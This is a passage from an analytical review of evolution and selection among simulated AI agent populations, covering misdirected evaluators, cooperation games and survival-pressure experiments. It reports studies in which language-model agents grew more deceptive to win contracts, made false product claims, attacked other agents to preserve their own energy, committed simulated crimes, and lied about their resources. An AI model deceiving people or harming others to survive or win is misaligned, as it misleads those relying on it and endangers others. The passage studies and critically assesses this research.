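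SUTO, as Jin and colleagues describe it, has removal but no copying of methods, so it tests only part of evolution by selection. The simulated researchers also choose existing papers to submit instead of doing their own research, so the simulation can't show whether careless methods would spread.

### A wrong evaluator in a working environment

In most of these examples, the same score guides every change in the population. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when an evaluator guides how agents change, while success in the real environment decides how many copies they leave. As in the model of tasks and rules of conduct, the environment rewards one of two actions in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest by probability matching. If the environment rewards an action with probability p and a share f of the lineage chooses it, the lineage loses

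R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of its growth rate per generation.

The population contains two lineages. One already has the right share and never changes. The other searches for improvements through agent-directed evolution. The evaluator has the wrong target and picks the variant closest to it. Learning then moves the lineage part of the remaining way to that target.

Lo and Zhao prove that the searching lineage approaches the wrong target at the same long-run rate as it would the right one, but its true loss settles at the value of R for the wrong target instead of disappearing.

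Suppose the right share is 60%, the searching lineage starts at 40%, and the evaluator's target is 50%. With the settings from Lo and Zhao's example and one variant per generation, the lineage's loss measured against the evaluator's target falls by about 99% in six generations. Its true loss falls from 8.1% of growth per generation to 2.0% and stays there. The evaluator still helps, despite its wrong target, because 50% lies between the starting share and the right one. With a target of 30%, the true loss would rise to 19%.

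Selection can correct the population even though no agent in the searching lineage ever detects the mistake, because the unchanged lineage grows faster and eventually takes over. In the theorem, the population's loss shrinks at a long-run rate of 2R, where R is again the loss at the wrong target. If the unchanged lineage starts as one agent in 10,000 and has a 2% advantage, it needs roughly 460 generations to reach half the population. A nearly correct evaluator does less harm, but selection takes much longer to remove that harm. If the evaluator's target is 55%, the unchanged lineage's advantage is only 0.5%, and it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

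This correction works only if a lineage already has the right behaviour, because the model has no mutation that could create one. That lineage must also survive and keep its behaviour, so it can't follow the wrong evaluator. The environment has to stay the same for long enough, and the population has to be very large. In a society of 20 agents, a 2% advantage is below the drift barrier of about 5%, so the right lineage would usually disappear by chance.

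Most importantly, removal and copying must depend on real success, not the evaluator's score. The token market failed this condition because the same charge determined which agents went bankrupt and which became parents. A designer could meet it by using a quick test to guide each agent's revisions and a separate, slower measure of results to determine which agents survive.

### Competition for contracts and audiences

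Even success in the real environment can measure the wrong thing. It moves a population only towards what the environment rewards, and a market may reward a convincing claim whether or not it is true.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for contracts. Each agent knew its own abilities, but the client saw only what the agents claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Agents given no guidance about honesty generally became more deceptive, and Ying and colleagues argue that deceptive tactics carried over to new contracts better than honest ones did. However, most agents made false claims even before revising their instructions, so competition seems mostly to have strengthened an existing habit.

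Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a game theory term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent revised its own instructions after a single session and no population was under selection. A test would need a population of deceptive agents, a few honest newcomers and a rule for copying the winners.

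In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages on the same subject, the audience chose one, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the chosen one. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. This is again training rather than selection among agents, because each model learned from choices between its own messages.

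The absolute rates were often low. In one model's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.3–1.4%, depending on the training method. The method that produced the higher rate barely changed the model's success against its untrained version, so the false claims may have been a side effect rather than the reason customers chose a pitch. In the other model's social media posts, disinformation became less common after training, even though the posts won more often.

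## Whether selection favours cooperation

In the arithmetic market, an agent's score depended only on its own answers. When agents deal with one another, their scores also depend on how their partners behave. A selfish agent can score near the top if the others are generous, while a helpful one scores near the bottom if they are selfish. A designer who copies the high scorers may therefore spread agents that benefit from others' help without helping in return.

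### Free-riders and their groups

In a public goods game, each of the n agents in a group either contributes one unit to a common pot or keeps it. The game multiplies the pot by k and divides it equally among all n agents. If c agents contribute, each contributor earns kc/n and each free-rider, who keeps its unit, earns kc/n + 1. When k is between 1 and n, the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each agent earns more by keeping its unit.

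With four agents and k = 2, the payoffs are:

| Contributors in the group | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 2 |

Free-riders earn more than contributors in every mixed group, but a group of free-riders earns half as much as a group of contributors. Which effect is stronger depends on how agents are grouped. Suppose one group has three contributors and one free-rider, and another has four free-riders. The contributors earn 1.5 on average, while the five free-riders earn only 1.3 because four of them are in a group with no contributors. A rule that copies agents in proportion to payoff would favour contributing here, but a rule that copies only the top scorer would still select the free-rider who earned 2.5.

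Price's covariance implies that, under a proportional rule, contributing spreads only if more than 1/k of the variation in behaviour lies between groups. In the example, 60% lies between groups, which exceeds the 50% threshold. But if groups of size n form at random, the share is only about 1/n, which is 25% in groups of four and 1.6% in groups of 64. Random grouping is therefore never enough when k is less than n. Contributing can then spread only if contributors meet one another more often than they would by chance, or change their behaviour in response to their partners.

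Luck in partners also makes the score noisy. If half the population contributes and groups of four form at random, a contributor outscores a free-rider from another group in 11% of comparisons after one game, but only 3% after four. In groups of 64, luck in partners averages out within a single game, and the contributor almost never outscores the free-rider. More games and larger groups make the score more reliable, which here only helps free-riding spread.

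### How reputation can make helping pay

In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly, and each can refuse to help a partner that refused before. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone because others will find out and be more willing to help the helper later.

The simplest version uses an image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. Donors help only agents whose score is high enough. Suppose helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. A donor that refuses saves c, but if the next donor knows its image score with probability q, the refusal loses it qb on average. Helping therefore pays if

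qb > c.

If help is worth twice what it costs, donors need to know one another's scores more than half the time.

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a free-rider lowers its own score. Unconditional helpers avoid this loss, so they can spread, and free-riders can exploit them once they are common. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight norms that solve this problem. Under all eight, an agent with a good reputation keeps it when it refuses to help someone with a bad one. Donors then need to know whom a recipient refused as well as how often. But according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these norms become unstable when information is private, noisy and incomplete, because agents start to disagree about who is good.

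Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out when purely self-interested agents could sustain this kind of helping. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. It also fails in an endless game if only the two agents involved see what happened. If everyone can see, or recipients report publicly on their donors, cooperation is possible as long as

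γ ≥ c/b,

where γ is how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor pays c now in return for b in the next round, which is worth γb today.

Even then, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by helping if nobody else does. Two societies with identical rules can therefore end up in opposite states because they started differently.

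### Vallinder and Hughes' Donor Game

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether selection would produce indirect reciprocity among language-model agents. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and alternated between donor and recipient for 12 rounds. A donor saw what share the recipient had given away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. This is about the minimum information donors need to follow a norm of justified refusal.

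Agents that receive in the last round have an unfair advantage. If every donor always gave away everything, the six last-round recipients would end with all the resources and the six donors with none, although all 12 had behaved identically. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran two games per generation, so that each agent was a last-round recipient once, and kept the six agents with the highest average resources.

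They also intended to rule out direct reciprocity by never pairing the same two agents twice. That isn't possible with 12 agents who alternate roles for 12 rounds, because each has only six possible partners. The repeat meetings probably mattered little, since donors didn't see enough of the history to repay particular partners reliably.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations each for three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up cooperation in three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash made only weak gains, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. With GPT-4o, average resources declined in all five runs, but they started so low that the change was tiny. Multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 gave the same pattern.

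The evolved strategies differed, as the outcomes did. A typical first-generation Claude strategy was to give 40% in the first round and then match the average of the donations the agent could see. By the tenth generation, one strategy was to open at 62%, give most weight to the recipient's last donation, and give less to anyone who had donated less than 24%. In the GPT-4o strategies that Vallinder and Hughes show, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

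Agents in the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. This fits the theory, since both outcomes are equilibria, but five runs are weak evidence. If first-generation generosity had no effect, the three most generous runs would still be the three successes one time in ten. A better test would be to start societies at chosen levels of generosity and see where each one ends.

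### What made Claude's societies more generous

Six agents survive in every generation, whether the society is rich or poor. A generous society therefore gets no extra copies for being rich. Selection favours generosity only if generous agents finish ahead of stingier ones in the same society.

Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations for Claude's better results. Its agents may have started out more generous, although they were not much more generous than Gemini's. Its strategies may have punished free-riders well enough that generous agents survived more often. Or Claude may have added some generosity each time it wrote a newcomer's strategy, which would be a copying bias.

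The direct evidence of selection for generosity is weak. In six of the ten generations in the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. If generosity had no effect on survival, there would still be about a 38% chance of six or more such generations. The evidence for copying bias is at least as good, because Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less so.

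Newcomers saw the survivors' scores and may have concluded that being generous would raise their own scores in a society that rewards it, so their generosity isn't necessarily a blind habit of the model. A neutral condition for the Donor Game would show how much generosity rises without selection, and hiding the scores from newcomers would show how much of the rise comes from reasoning about the scores.

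Reputation mattered. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step of history instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. Part of the effect may come from donors using the longer record to gauge how generous the whole society is, rather than to judge individuals.

In another version, donors could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's resources. With this option, more of Claude's runs improved substantially. But its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, about four times across all five runs, so punishment itself can't have removed many free-riders. The threat may have been enough, or the better results may have been luck, given how much Claude's runs varied. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Punishment destroys resources on both sides, so it helps a society only if agents seldom have to use it.

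Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. However, Vallinder and Hughes' agents didn't know how long the game would last, so they couldn't reason backwards from the last round. One evolved Claude strategy had a special rule for the final 14% of rounds, but the rule never took effect.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun the Donor Game on newer models. The closest test, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into programs. Pairs of programs played 1,000 rounds. A Moran process with 12 agents was then run 500 times for each condition, each run ending when one of the three attitudes had taken over.

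The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models wrote their strategies from the plainest of three prompts. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

| | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, noisy | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
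| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without noise, selection worked strongly against aggression, even when aggressive agents started as the majority. The programs could respond directly to the partner that had defected. With Claude's strategies, an aggressive agent earned about 1 point a round against another aggressive agent and about 1.9 against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents earned 3. With noise, the results moved most of the way back to chance. Noise therefore removed most of the advantage of cooperating rather than making aggression advantageous, probably because programs retaliated against accidental defections.

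Strategies labelled "aggressive" also vary in how destructive they are. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies before the runs, the aggressive attitude took over in 23% of noiseless runs that started with equal numbers of each attitude, up from 2%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies had become much less destructive, earning 2.4 points a round from each other, compared with 1 point for mutual defection.

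GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the Donor Game. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but the ranking of Claude above Gemini above GPT probably describes three models from 2024 rather than their makers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also suggests this, since it reports that cooperation differs across both providers and generations.

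Other results suggest that newer models respond more to incentives. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect when a dilemma is played only once. Zhu and colleagues let agents in a donation game publish comments on how their partners had behaved, in five tones from praise to condemnation. This increased cooperation, and the group gradually shut out persistent defectors. Reasoning models helped when reputation made it worthwhile and refused when helping could not benefit them later, while ordinary chat models often helped even when it left them worse off. Without the comments, GPT-4o Mini still cooperated 36% of the time, and two of the other chat models never did. The experiment did not remove or copy agents, so it is unknown whether the habit of commenting on partners would survive selection.

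### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues studied a case without reputation. Each of 512 users had an assistant that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and was instructed to be either collective or selfish. For each game, every model had written 512 strategies under each instruction and turned them into programs. Users compared payoffs under the Fermi rule and copied a peer's choice of model and instruction. They then drew a new program at random from the set for that model and instruction, so an unusually good program couldn't spread by itself.

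The assistants played 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64, and saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round. There were three games:

- The public goods game had k = 2, as in the table above.
- In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 units if at least half the group contributed. Free-riders also kept their own unit.
- In the common pool game, agents harvested a resource such as a forest. If everyone showed restraint, the stock grew back completely. If everyone harvested a full stock intensively, it was gone after one round.

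The table gives each type's final share of users, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

| | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
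| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All collective users | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% score in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group would score if nobody contributed. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the worst possible outcome is to fall one contributor short, which wastes all the other contributions.

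GPT's selfish strategies won the most imitators in two of the three large-group games, but they were also the worst ones for everybody to have, which is the free-rider pattern again. When Willis and colleagues had each model's strategies play only among themselves, groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies earned almost the lowest possible welfare in the public goods game. The program closest to the average of that set defected in the first round, and stopped contributing for good after two rounds in a row in which fewer than half of the others contributed. A group of its copies would never contribute.

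Group selection is probably not the main reason for the better results in small groups. Willis and colleagues attribute the results to it because groups of four sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups do well. As the condition on variation shows, however, random groups of four are too mixed to protect agents that contribute unconditionally. If the result came from chance groupings, it should also weaken when each agent plays more games, but increasing the number from 4 to 16 per generation changed the collective share by at most two percentage points.

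A likelier reason is that the strategies react to one another over the 20 rounds. In a group of four, each agent has only three partners. Gemini's collective strategies came closest to contributing only if all three had just contributed, so a free-rider soon loses the others' contributions. No such rule works well in an anonymous group of 64, because agents will almost never cooperate if they stop contributing whenever there is a single free-rider, but if they tolerate a few, no individual has a reason to contribute.

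Selection was also weak in these simulations. Random changes of instruction alone would keep the collective share at 50% on average, so shares of 40% and 56% don't show much selection in either direction. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength β from 1 to 4, the collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common pool game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes the same tendency in evolutionary models, where larger payoffs act as stronger selection and agents that always defect take over as payoffs grow.

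Welfare in the common pool game rose to 94% under stronger selection, even though 87% of users by then had Gemini's selfish strategies. These strategies preserve the resource well in groups of four. Those users would be a poor choice for larger groups, where even Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare. How a strategy behaves in a group of a given size matters more than whether the agent was instructed to be selfish or collective.

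These simulations leave out most of what might sustain cooperation. Users can't see one another's programs, and the assistants can't communicate, build reputations or punish anyone in particular. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where imitation leads, not a forecast. *CoopEval* compared four kinds of mechanism for supporting cooperation and found that contracts and mediators worked best with capable models. Contracts let agents agree on payments that depend on the outcome, and mediators let them delegate the decision.

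### Paying agents for the difference they make

A designer who controls the scoring can also change what agents compete on. In the public goods game with k = 2, each contribution adds 2 units to the group's earnings and takes 1 from the contributor, so the group gains 1. If each agent were scored on the gain its own choice brings the group, instead of on its own earnings, a contributor would score 1 and a free-rider 0, whatever the group's size or the others' choices.

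*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) applies a similar idea to group judgement. In its model, about 10,000 individuals vote to predict a yes-or-no outcome that depends on several factors. Each individual observes only one factor and forms an opinion from it. Individuals then imitate peers with higher payoffs, so the payoff rule determines which opinions spread.

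Rewarding individuals for their own accuracy works badly for the group. Suppose the outcome depends on the sum of three independent, normally distributed factors with equal weight. An individual that watches one of them is right about 70% of the time. If a third of the population watches each factor, the errors cancel and the vote is always right. But if one factor is even slightly more informative than the others, individuals who watch it get more reward, everyone copies them, and the vote is right only about 70% of the time.

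A rule called feedback avoids this by paying

opinion × (truth − group prediction),

where yes counts as +1 and no as −1. The payoff is zero when the group is right. When the group is wrong, individuals who disagreed with it gain and those who agreed lose. If everybody watches the first factor, the group errs when the other two outweigh it, so individuals who watch those two earn more and spread. With a single vote, this rule produced nearly perfect accuracy on problems where the factors simply add up.

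A single vote fails when factors interact. If the answer is yes only when two factors are both high or both low, neither factor alone predicts the answer, and no weighted sum of them gives the right one. Wang and colleagues prove that a single vote can't solve such problems under any payoff rule, but voting in groups can, at least roughly. One group could vote yes when both factors are high, another when both are low, and a third always. The majority of the three groups then gives the right answer in most cases.

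Groups alone were not enough, because ordinary feedback also rewards or penalises individuals whose opinions had no effect on their group's verdict. Wang and colleagues therefore gave feedback to individuals only when their opinion was pivotal, that is, when removing it or adding a second copy of it could change the verdict. With this rule and 101 groups, the population reached 92% to 97% accuracy on four problems with two factors. Both the rule and the groups were necessary on the problems with interactions, where pivotal feedback with a single vote did no better than chance, and neither did groups with ordinary feedback.

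An intermediate number of groups worked best, because one large group can't represent an interaction between factors, and individuals in very small groups have too few others to imitate. Adding layers of voting also improved accuracy, provided that an individual was rewarded only when its opinion was pivotal at every layer above it. On a problem with six interacting factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four.

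This setting is more favourable than those of most simulated societies. The model requires somebody to know the truth after each round and work out who was pivotal, and Wang and colleagues note that real institutions may misjudge this. Individuals in the model also compare their long-run average payoffs without random error, and selection is extremely strong.

The pivotal rule would work badly with short tests. In one of the best three-layer structures, with about 39 individuals per group and 51 groups in each of five blocs, an individual whose peers all voted at random would be pivotal at both levels in only about 6% of rounds. Even in those rounds, it scores nothing if the population is right. After 20 rounds most individuals would probably have a score of exactly zero, and imitation between individuals with equal scores is only drift.

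## Survival pressure and agents that know they can be removed

In the arithmetic market, agents went bankrupt without ever learning that they could. Many other simulations tell agents that they can die and then record how they behave. Researchers use the term "survival pressure" for three different situations:

- A program removes agents with low scores, as in population based training.
- Agents die when they run out of resources, and nobody gives them a score.
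- Agents read that they may be removed, whether or not this ever happens.

These are evolution only if newcomers inherit traits from the survivors. In *TerraLingua*, for example, an agent can use some of its energy to produce a child that inherits its personality traits with small changes, so a shortage of food could drive evolution.

Without inheritance, agents can only react to the threat of removal. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told debating agents that the loser would be removed from the platform. These agents boasted and used inflammatory language more often than agents in an ordinary debate, and a fair judge reduced this behavior. The threat also turned the debate into a contest that somebody had to lose, which may explain part of the effect.

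### Evolution without a score

A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute dropped the score but kept inheritance. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds with populations of over 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small neural network. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. Every agent must contain some biomass, and the total amount never changes. Agents die if they run short of resources for too long or if another agent kills them, and those that survive these dangers eventually die of old age. An agent with enough spare resources can produce a child, which receives a copy of the parent's network with small random changes. The networks don't learn during an agent's life, so behaviour changes only through mutation and selection.

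One world was a beach with water on one side. Agents that wandered onto land often couldn't find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass on the beach. In one run, this moved almost all the biomass out of the water within 125,000 steps, and the last agent died around step 185,000. In a similar run where agents could sense compass directions, some began to "mine" the land around step 150,000, walking inland to eat and returning to drink. They cleared the beach of biomass by step 200,000, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps.

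Bejjani and colleagues usually ran each condition four times. In the largest beach world, mining appeared in all four runs when agents had a compass and in one of four when they didn't. Agents with a compass learned to mine in every run in worlds of at least 256 by 256 cells, while populations in smaller worlds were more likely to die out first. On an island, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water, all four populations with a compass learned to mine and survived. Two of the four died out around a lake, where no such simple rule works.

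The founding networks had random weights, so they couldn't have learned to forage from human writing. Mining is therefore strong evidence of evolved behaviour. The evidence on predation is less clear. Agents with vision attacked relatively rarely but killed a target in about 75% of attacks. Some blind populations also had high kill rates, apparently because their agents crowded together, so accurate hunting isn't the only possible explanation for a high kill rate.

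*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the Kempner Institute's own account of the study, presents it as a proof of principle that intelligent behaviour can emerge without rewards or stated goals. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, says it isn't meant to provide a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term. He also suggests that large populations do better because an early accident is less likely to wipe them out.

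These claims seem reasonable, as long as "no objective" doesn't mean that evolution had no direction. The designers chose where the water was and how many resources a child required, and these choices determined which agents left the most offspring. A designer who uses this method avoids the risk of a score that rewards the wrong behaviour, but has to influence behaviour indirectly, by changing the world the agents live in.

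### Language-model agents that read about death

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about hunger, danger and death before any simulation starts. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, where agents could move, gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack. The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them that they would die without energy and could take it by killing other agents.

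In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so an agent could roughly double its remaining life by killing the other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model and prompt.

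Adding one sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate from 83% to 17%. With six trials per prompt, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop is evidence of a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less when it was only a game. But GPT-4o could equally have been playing the role that the prompt implied. They also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" and "attack and eliminate", with similar results, but these changes renamed the action without altering the rule about death.

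In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When told in the prompt that the route crossed poison and stepping on it would soon kill it, GPT-4o complied in 33% of trials, down from 100%. Three other models also complied in 33% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

This doesn't show that the agents valued survival more than the task, because an agent that dies can't collect the treasure. The models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison may well have killed them before they arrived, and an agent that expected this had no reason to enter.

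Agents could reproduce in some of these experiments, but all agents in a population shared the same instructions and model, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in the text the models learned from.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with five small models, in which agents used energy for every token they produced. A model with 4 billion parameters used 30 units per 1,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion used 45. Agents earned 200 units for answering an easy test question and 800 for a hard one. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

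Hansen and colleagues ran every condition on the same five sets of questions. Although agents were prompted to survive, they rarely chose sabotage when it was available and took little energy. When prompted to maximise the whole group's energy, some agents donated so much to restart others that they themselves shut down. A warning about death doesn't always produce aggression. These results don't contradict Masumori and Ikegami's, because shutdown was reversible in Hansen and colleagues' study and the two studies had no models in common.

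### Whether cooperation peaks at medium pressure

In psychology, the Yerkes-Dodson law holds that performance is best at a medium level of stress. Pasichnyk (2026) claims in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* that cooperation among language-model agents follows the same pattern. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a 9-by-9 grid for up to 60 turns. They could gather food, trade, fight, rest or train. Each turn, every agent used up a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and an agent with no food died.

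The main comparison uses only six of the study's 22 runs, with two at an upkeep of 2 and one at each of the other levels. The table shows one of the two runs at an upkeep of 2. The other had 12 trades and 85 attacks.

| Upkeep | Turns | Survivors | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 | 11.7 |
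| 5 | 60 | 2 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 58 | 1 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 | 9.5 |

Completed trades peak at an upkeep of 5, even after adjusting for the smaller number of actions at high pressure. But the share of actions in which agents tried to trade is highest at an upkeep of 7, at 9.5%. The number of attacks falls steeply as upkeep rises, mostly because fewer agents survive to attack, while the attack rate changes much less.

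The peak depends on a single run. Pasichnyk argues that results vary little between runs because the two runs with an upkeep of 2 had 11 and 12 trades. But on an earlier version of the simulator, two pilot runs with the same upkeep and number of resource sites had 37 and 4. That gap is larger than the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points. In a broader set of 13 runs, trades were highest at an upkeep of 4, but the maximum was only 6, and the supply of resources changed along with upkeep.

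Some decline at extreme pressure is almost inevitable. With an upkeep of 15, the game lasted five turns, which left little time to trade. The evidence doesn't establish a peak at medium pressure. A proper test would need many runs at each pressure level.

Pasichnyk also replaced the threat of starvation with competition to reproduce. Eight agents could propose to have a child, and eight others could accept or refuse. At the end, 12 of the 19 agents, including three children, were alive, although the paper describes a setting in which all agents survive but not all reproduce. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in the table's starvation run with the same upkeep.

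This comparison consists of one run per condition, and the two runs also differed in grid size, length and available actions. The paper reports that competition to reproduce led to communication that was absent under survival pressure, but agents in the starvation runs had no action for sending messages. Children inherited a mix of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, with random changes, but no agent inherited a strategy. Three births in 40 turns are far too few to show evolution.

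### Five worlds with different models

The company Emergence AI ran a longer and more open-ended experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with over 40 locations, where ten agents had access to live news and could vote on laws. The researchers ran five such worlds for 15 days, with the same rules and the same ten roles. In each of four worlds, a single model controlled all the agents, while the fifth used a mixture of models. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they could earn credits, ask for them or steal them.

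The company's blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these totals for punches, thefts and arson:

| Model | Agents alive at the end, out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

These figures come from one representative run of each world. The company ran each world "several times", without giving the number, and reports that the overall pattern was the same in every run. The counts also call for some caution, because Akkil and colleagues' breakdown for the mixed world adds up to 237 crimes rather than 352.

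Crime rates had little relation to survival. Gemini's agents committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day and Grok's committed them at a similar rate, but all of Gemini's agents survived and all of Grok's died. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive, even though they had read in their prompt, in capital letters, that they would die without energy. This suggests that reading about death does not reliably trigger a drive to survive.

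The Claude world had no crime, but its agents lied about their resources in 18 cases, the most in any world. Akkil and colleagues found these cases by checking agents' claims against the record of payments. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits left and would soon shut down when it still had some.

The prompts encouraged some of the conflict. They described punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, although they also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to create conflict, including through physical confrontation, and the description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". All the worlds had the same prompts, so this wording can't explain the differences between models, but it does make the crime rates a poor guide to how the models would behave under ordinary instructions.

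Akkil and colleagues also claim that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three, so the difference in roles may explain some of the drop.

Kade, a Claude agent, committed no crimes in the Claude world but three in the mixed world, after another agent had twice burned down its home. This looks more like retaliation than a lasting change in norms. Kade committed the three crimes over 4,122 actions. An agent with that rate would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none in 1,826 actions, the number Kade took in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations and don't claim that the models caused them.

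No trait passed from one agent to another by descent, because no world gained a new agent. Agents could vote to create one, and those in the mixed world approved a proposal, but the new agent never appeared. The five worlds therefore show how different models react to the same situation over time.

Customs could still evolve in such a society. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that evolution among language-model agents occurs in their surrounding culture, such as conventions, shared stories and accumulated knowledge. The agents in the Claude world added 32 articles to their constitution. To show selection among such rules, researchers would have to record competing versions and find that some spread more than others for reasons other than chance.

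### Separating evolved behaviour from role-play

Suppose that agents in a simulated society become more aggressive over 20 generations. They may have read that they could die and acted out a role they learned in training, or aggressive agents may have left more copies. A researcher can separate these explanations by varying what agents are told about dying independently of the rule that determines which agents are removed.

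| | Low scorers are removed and high scorers copied | Removal and copying are random |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read that they may be removed | Reaction, selection and copying bias | Reaction and copying bias |
| Agents read nothing about removal | Selection and copying bias | Copying bias |

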